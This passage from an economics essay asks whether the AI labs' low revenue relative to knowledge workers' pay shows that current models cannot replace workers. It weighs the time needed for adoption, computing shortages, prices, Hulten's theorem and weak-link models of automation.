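### Time needed for adoption

Patel rejects the common explanation that AI revenue is low because companies take years to adopt any new technology. He calls it "cope", an excuse for what the models can't do. He argues that an AI employee could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies could share whatever they learned. Hiring a person is risky because employers can't easily tell who is good, but a company that had tested one copy of a model could start another. Since companies regularly hire people despite this risk, they should take on capable AI even faster. He also cites the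 researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants find work in a new economy right away.

Patel put this to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Amodei replied that AI would spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. A developer can set up Claude Code easily, yet large companies start using it months later than start-ups do. Lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and someone has to justify spending $50 million and then work out how 3,000 developers will use it. Amodei also said that today's models were not AGI, and that people in the industry would know if they were. He did not claim that companies already had AI that could replace their staff.

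Patel's comparison with hiring works best for AI that can take over a whole job. A company hiring an accountant already knows what the accountant will do and who will check the work. If AI can do only 60% of an accountant's tasks, the company has to divide up the work again and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Adoption can therefore be slow because the AI is not yet a full replacement. In that case, slow adoption is a reason for low revenue, and Patel's conclusion is still correct.

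Workers can keep their jobs for years after a technology is able to replace them. Telephone companies had equipment that could fully replace their switchboard operators, but they took about 20 years to do it, from 1920 to 1940, according to *What remains scarce after AGI*. The comparison with AI is imperfect because telephone companies had to install machinery in one exchange after another, and a company that buys AI over the internet doesn't.

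Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than how fast the models improve. Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. They allow that the effects could be large. In an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Narayanan added in July that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

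A drug company that has to wait for trials won't pay for a thousand times more drug discovery, so their argument is a good reason to doubt that capable AI would quickly earn trillions. But they agree with Patel about today's models. They see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Delays like drug trials and the limits of today's models could each explain low revenue, so low revenue can't show which matters more.

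The timing of revenue growth supports Patel's argument. Anthropic's run rate rose about ninefold in ten months after its models became much better at programming, so customers can adopt AI quickly once it is good enough. But programmers are unusually willing to try new software, and five customers supplied a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Adoption is slower elsewhere. A PwC survey cited in Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* found that 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. This could mean that companies are slow to adopt AI or that agents aren't much use to most people yet.

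Halting model improvement and measuring how much revenue still grew would separate the two causes. You and Bye guess that if the two labs passed $300 billion in annual revenue and progress then froze in August 2027, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. That would be roughly a threefold increase from adoption alone, which is large but far less than 230-fold.

### Limited computing capacity

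According to The Tribune, Anthropic says in its filing that customers consistently want more computing than it has. This shortage matters to Patel's argument because AI workers need chips to run.

In the August interview, Patel supposed that a gigawatt of computing might sustain about a million white-collar workers. That is one kilowatt each, roughly what a single AI chip and its cooling use. Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have more than five gigawatts by the end of 2026, and that labs use about 40% of their computing to serve customers. If the models could fully replace people who earn $100,000 a year, customers would pay at most that much for each AI worker:

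| | Computing | AI workers | Revenue per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labs' computing for customers, end of 2026 | 4 gigawatts | 4 million | $400 billion |
| All of the labs' computing | 10 gigawatts | 10 million | $1 trillion |
| Replacing $30 trillion of work | 300 gigawatts | 300 million | $30 trillion |

So even with models as good as people, the labs could earn only about $400 billion a year, or 1.3% of knowledge workers' pay. Most of the 230-fold gap would exist regardless of what the models could do. Dylan Patel expects the world to have only a little over 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028.

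Revenue per gigawatt is therefore a fairer test than revenue divided by wages. The labs' $131 billion comes to about $33 billion for each gigawatt that serves customers, a third of the $100 billion in the example. That suggests the models are worth less than the people they would replace, as Patel says, but the comparison depends almost entirely on his supposition that a gigawatt could sustain a million workers. The labs' revenue would already slightly exceed the workers' pay if a gigawatt could sustain 300,000 of them, but would be 3% of it if a gigawatt could sustain ten million.

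The shortage doesn't fully explain the labs' sales. OpenAI's run rate stopped growing in October and November, and the company missed its internal projections even after cutting prices on its cheaper models. It would have had little reason to cut prices if it could sell everything it produced.

The labs also choose to keep most of their computing for research and training. If they sold all of it at current prices, their run rate would be about $330 billion. Dylan Patel thinks they will devote a growing share to research, because better models will be worth more to them than extra sales today. A lab with extremely capable AI might therefore sell little access to it.

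A shortage of computing also lets people keep jobs that AI could do. Suppose a chip can earn $500 an hour designing other chips or $50 an hour filling in insurance forms. Nobody will use it for the forms while chip design needs more computing, so a person will go on filling them in. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* makes this argument at length and stresses that it holds only while something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way.

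### Prices below wages

If computing were plentiful, competition would push the price of an AI worker towards the cost of running it. Dylan Patel estimates that computing costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt. An AI worker that used one kilowatt would therefore cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year to run, for work that now costs $100,000. The employer would keep most of the difference or pass it on to its customers.

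Dwarkesh Patel predicts in his essay that competition between labs will stay fierce, since no lab has kept a lead for long. This prediction fits poorly with his assumption that labs would collect trillions as soon as their models were good enough. The measured fall in AI prices and the large gains to users also suggest that the labs receive only part of what their models are worth. For example, Dylan Patel says the trading firm Jane Street makes far more from using AI than Anthropic makes in profit from selling it.

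Competition can't explain the whole gap, though. Replacing $30 trillion of work at 10% to 15% of its price would still bring in $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, at least 23 times what the labs earn now.

This explanation also can't be combined with the shortage of computing as if each reduced revenue separately. When computing is scarce, customers bid up its price, so an AI worker costs nearly as much as a person. When it is plentiful, prices can fall to cost, but the labs then have the capacity to replace far more people. Late 2026 looks more like a shortage, because renting an H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, costs more than it did three years ago, even though much better chips are now available.

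### Unreleased models

Revenue also doesn't directly measure the abilities of models that aren't for sale. In August, Dylan Patel said OpenAI was holding back its Astra model and Anthropic hadn't released its best model either, largely because of safety concerns and regulation. He thought the best model in existence had been trained in February.

OpenAI has since released Astra. The company's run rate has grown by no more than about $10 billion since August, so whatever Astra added to sales was tiny compared with knowledge workers' pay. One release is limited evidence, and the labs still have stronger models they don't sell. A delay of six months or a year is also long when revenue can quadruple in a year. Patel's argument applies only to the models that customers have had time to try.

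### Hulten's theorem

Patel's opponents sometimes make a different point, that AI can have a large effect on the economy while its share of GDP stays small. The usual starting point is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In a competitive economy,

percentage gain in output ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage gain in its productivity.

In the four-company economy, the AI lab had sales of $80 and GDP was $400, so the lab's sales equaled 20% of GDP. If the lab becomes 1% more productive, it can supply another $0.80 of AI, or 0.2% of GDP, with the same inputs. The formula uses sales instead of value added because a more productive lab gets more out of everything it uses, including the computing it buys from others.

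The labs' sales are about 0.4% of US GDP. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that a dollar bought roughly 16 times as many answers after a year. If AI's productivity rose by that much, a gain of 1,500%, the formula gives 0.4% × 1,500%, or 6% more output. But economists often use logarithms for large changes, and 0.4% × ln 16 is only 1.1%. The two methods give similar results only when the gain is small, such as 1%.

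David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi explained in 2019 why the theorem fails for large changes. An industry's share of GDP doesn't stay fixed while its productivity changes, and the result depends on how easily its product can replace other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, an input that becomes cheaper takes a larger share of spending. If it is below 1, the share falls. The table applies a 16-fold gain to an input that starts with a 0.4% share:

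| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in output | AI's share afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Perfect substitutes | 6.0% | 6.0% |

AI that could replace workers would be near the bottom of this table, where better AI means a larger share. This supports Patel's view, because revenue should then rise a lot when models become able to do people's jobs. The labs' share did quadruple during 2026, although extra computing capacity and new customers would also have raised it.

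Baqaee and Farhi found that when inputs are hard to replace, Hulten's formula overstates gains and understates losses. Allowing for this tripled the estimated damage from the 1970s energy crisis. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, losing 90% of the AI would reduce output by 3.5%, about ten times what the formula gives. An input's small share of GDP is therefore a poor measure of what would happen if the input disappeared.

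### AI's income when people are the bottleneck

The contrast between size and effect is clearest when AI and human work are both essential. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the two start with equal weights. Then

output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ AI + 0.5 ÷ human work).

With one unit of each, output is 1 and AI earns half of all income. Now increase the amount of AI and leave human work unchanged:

| AI input | Output | AI's share of income | AI's income |
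| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% | 0 |

A hundredfold increase in AI nearly doubles output, but AI's share of income falls from 50% to about 1%, and its total income falls by 96%. Almost all the benefit goes to workers, because human work now limits output and adding more AI barely increases it.

Low AI revenue can therefore accompany a very large gain in output. But AI earns little in this example because the workers are still essential. Someone who uses the example to argue that today's AI has large effects may be right. It doesn't support the claim that AI could replace people, though, and on that question it is consistent with Patel's view.

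The economist Luis Garicano says in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that companies could automate many knowledge tasks even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, but that the steps they can't automate will limit growth. He notes that translators have as much work as before, even though translation seems like a solved problem. Either the models can't do the whole job, or cheaper translation has increased demand for it.

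Sometimes the remaining step is one that customers want a person to do. Imas imagines a doctor whose paperwork and phone calls are automated, but whose patients will pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a human. AI might be able to deliver the diagnosis well, but the money would still go to the doctor. Imas says nobody has the data to tell how many jobs are like this.

### Weak links in past automation

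In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model the whole economy as a set of tasks that depend on one another in this way. They call these tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output. They use an elasticity of 0.3, which makes the bottleneck tighter. In the two-input example above, this would mean that a hundredfold increase in AI raised output by only 35%.

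Their best evidence is what happened to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%, because computing became cheaper faster than businesses found new uses for it. The drop in that share does not mean that computers have stopped mattering since 2000.

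Jones and Tonetti's figure of 3.3% annual productivity growth in US agriculture implies that farms became about ten times as productive between 1950 and 2021. Over the same period, farming fell from roughly 7% of GDP to about 1%, because people don't eat ten times as much. Electricity sales are less than 2% of US GDP, although most businesses would have to close without electricity.

Farming also counts against Patel's claim that AI able to replace workers would earn close to their wages. A combine harvester does the work of dozens of people, but farmers don't pay its manufacturer dozens of workers' wages.

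In Jones and Tonetti's model, however, a company switches to a machine as soon as it costs no more than the worker, and the machine's price falls below the worker's wage only later. If AI gradually becomes able to do people's jobs, its revenue should therefore be high relative to their wages at first. This makes low revenue from a new technology better evidence that it can't replace workers than low revenue from an old one. The argument wouldn't apply if a new model could suddenly do a job for a tenth of the worker's wage.

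Most past growth came from automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with much better machines for the tasks already automated. They were studying growth in general rather than testing AI, and they relied on ChatGPT's estimates of when each task was automated, a measurement they call "heroic".

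Most of the gains from removing bottlenecks come when few are left. In the two-input formula, output doubles if unlimited AI does half of the work, rises tenfold if it does 90%, and rises a hundredfold if it does 99%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up a lot only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. But *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that even an economy with permanent bottlenecks could have enormous one-off gains before reaching them.

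Jones and Tonetti's projections depend on how fast automation proceeds. If it continues at its past pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite by about 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation comes too late even in their fastest scenario, where growth reaches 13% by 2040, and predicts growth of at least 30%.

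AI also may not follow the path of computers. Trammell argues that machines keep making new kinds of goods, so people don't run out of things to buy from them. He imagines a Mongolian economist in 1400 who expects people to get all the horses and yogurt they want and then spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people bought cars and phones, and singers remained a tiny part of the economy. If new uses for AI appear as quickly as AI improves, its share of income could keep rising, and the higher rent on H100 chips suggests that this is happening now.

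### Strength of the evidence

Low revenue is strong evidence that AI has not taken over most knowledge work. If AI did that work for even a tenth of the workers' pay, it would bring in about $3 trillion a year. The labs earn $131 billion, and most knowledge workers still have jobs.

Low AI revenue is only moderate evidence that the released models couldn't replace workers. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that they could. If they couldn't, revenue this low is almost certain. If they could, it might still be 40% likely, because limited computing capacity and slow adoption would also hold revenue down. The low revenue should then raise the probability that they couldn't from 50% to 71% (1 ÷ 1.4). The 40% is a guess, but it would have to be much lower for low revenue to be nearly conclusive evidence.

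Patel's own experience also suggests, more directly, that AI cannot yet replace workers. He has spent years trying to use AI for parts of his work, such as picking the best clips from an interview transcript. He told Amodei that he would rate the models' work on this at perhaps seven out of ten, but that he couldn't teach them to improve as he would a new employee, so he still hired people. One employer's experience proves little, but this evidence doesn't depend on assumptions about chips, prices or procurement.

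As computing capacity grows, low revenue will become stronger evidence that AI cannot yet replace workers. Dylan Patel thinks it is possible but very ambitious for the two labs to have 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028. With 40% of that capacity serving customers, AI as good as a white-collar worker could earn up to $4 trillion a year if priced at US salaries, or $400 billion to $600 billion if competition had pushed prices down to today's computing costs. If the labs had that much capacity and still earned only $200 billion, a chip shortage would no longer be a good explanation.
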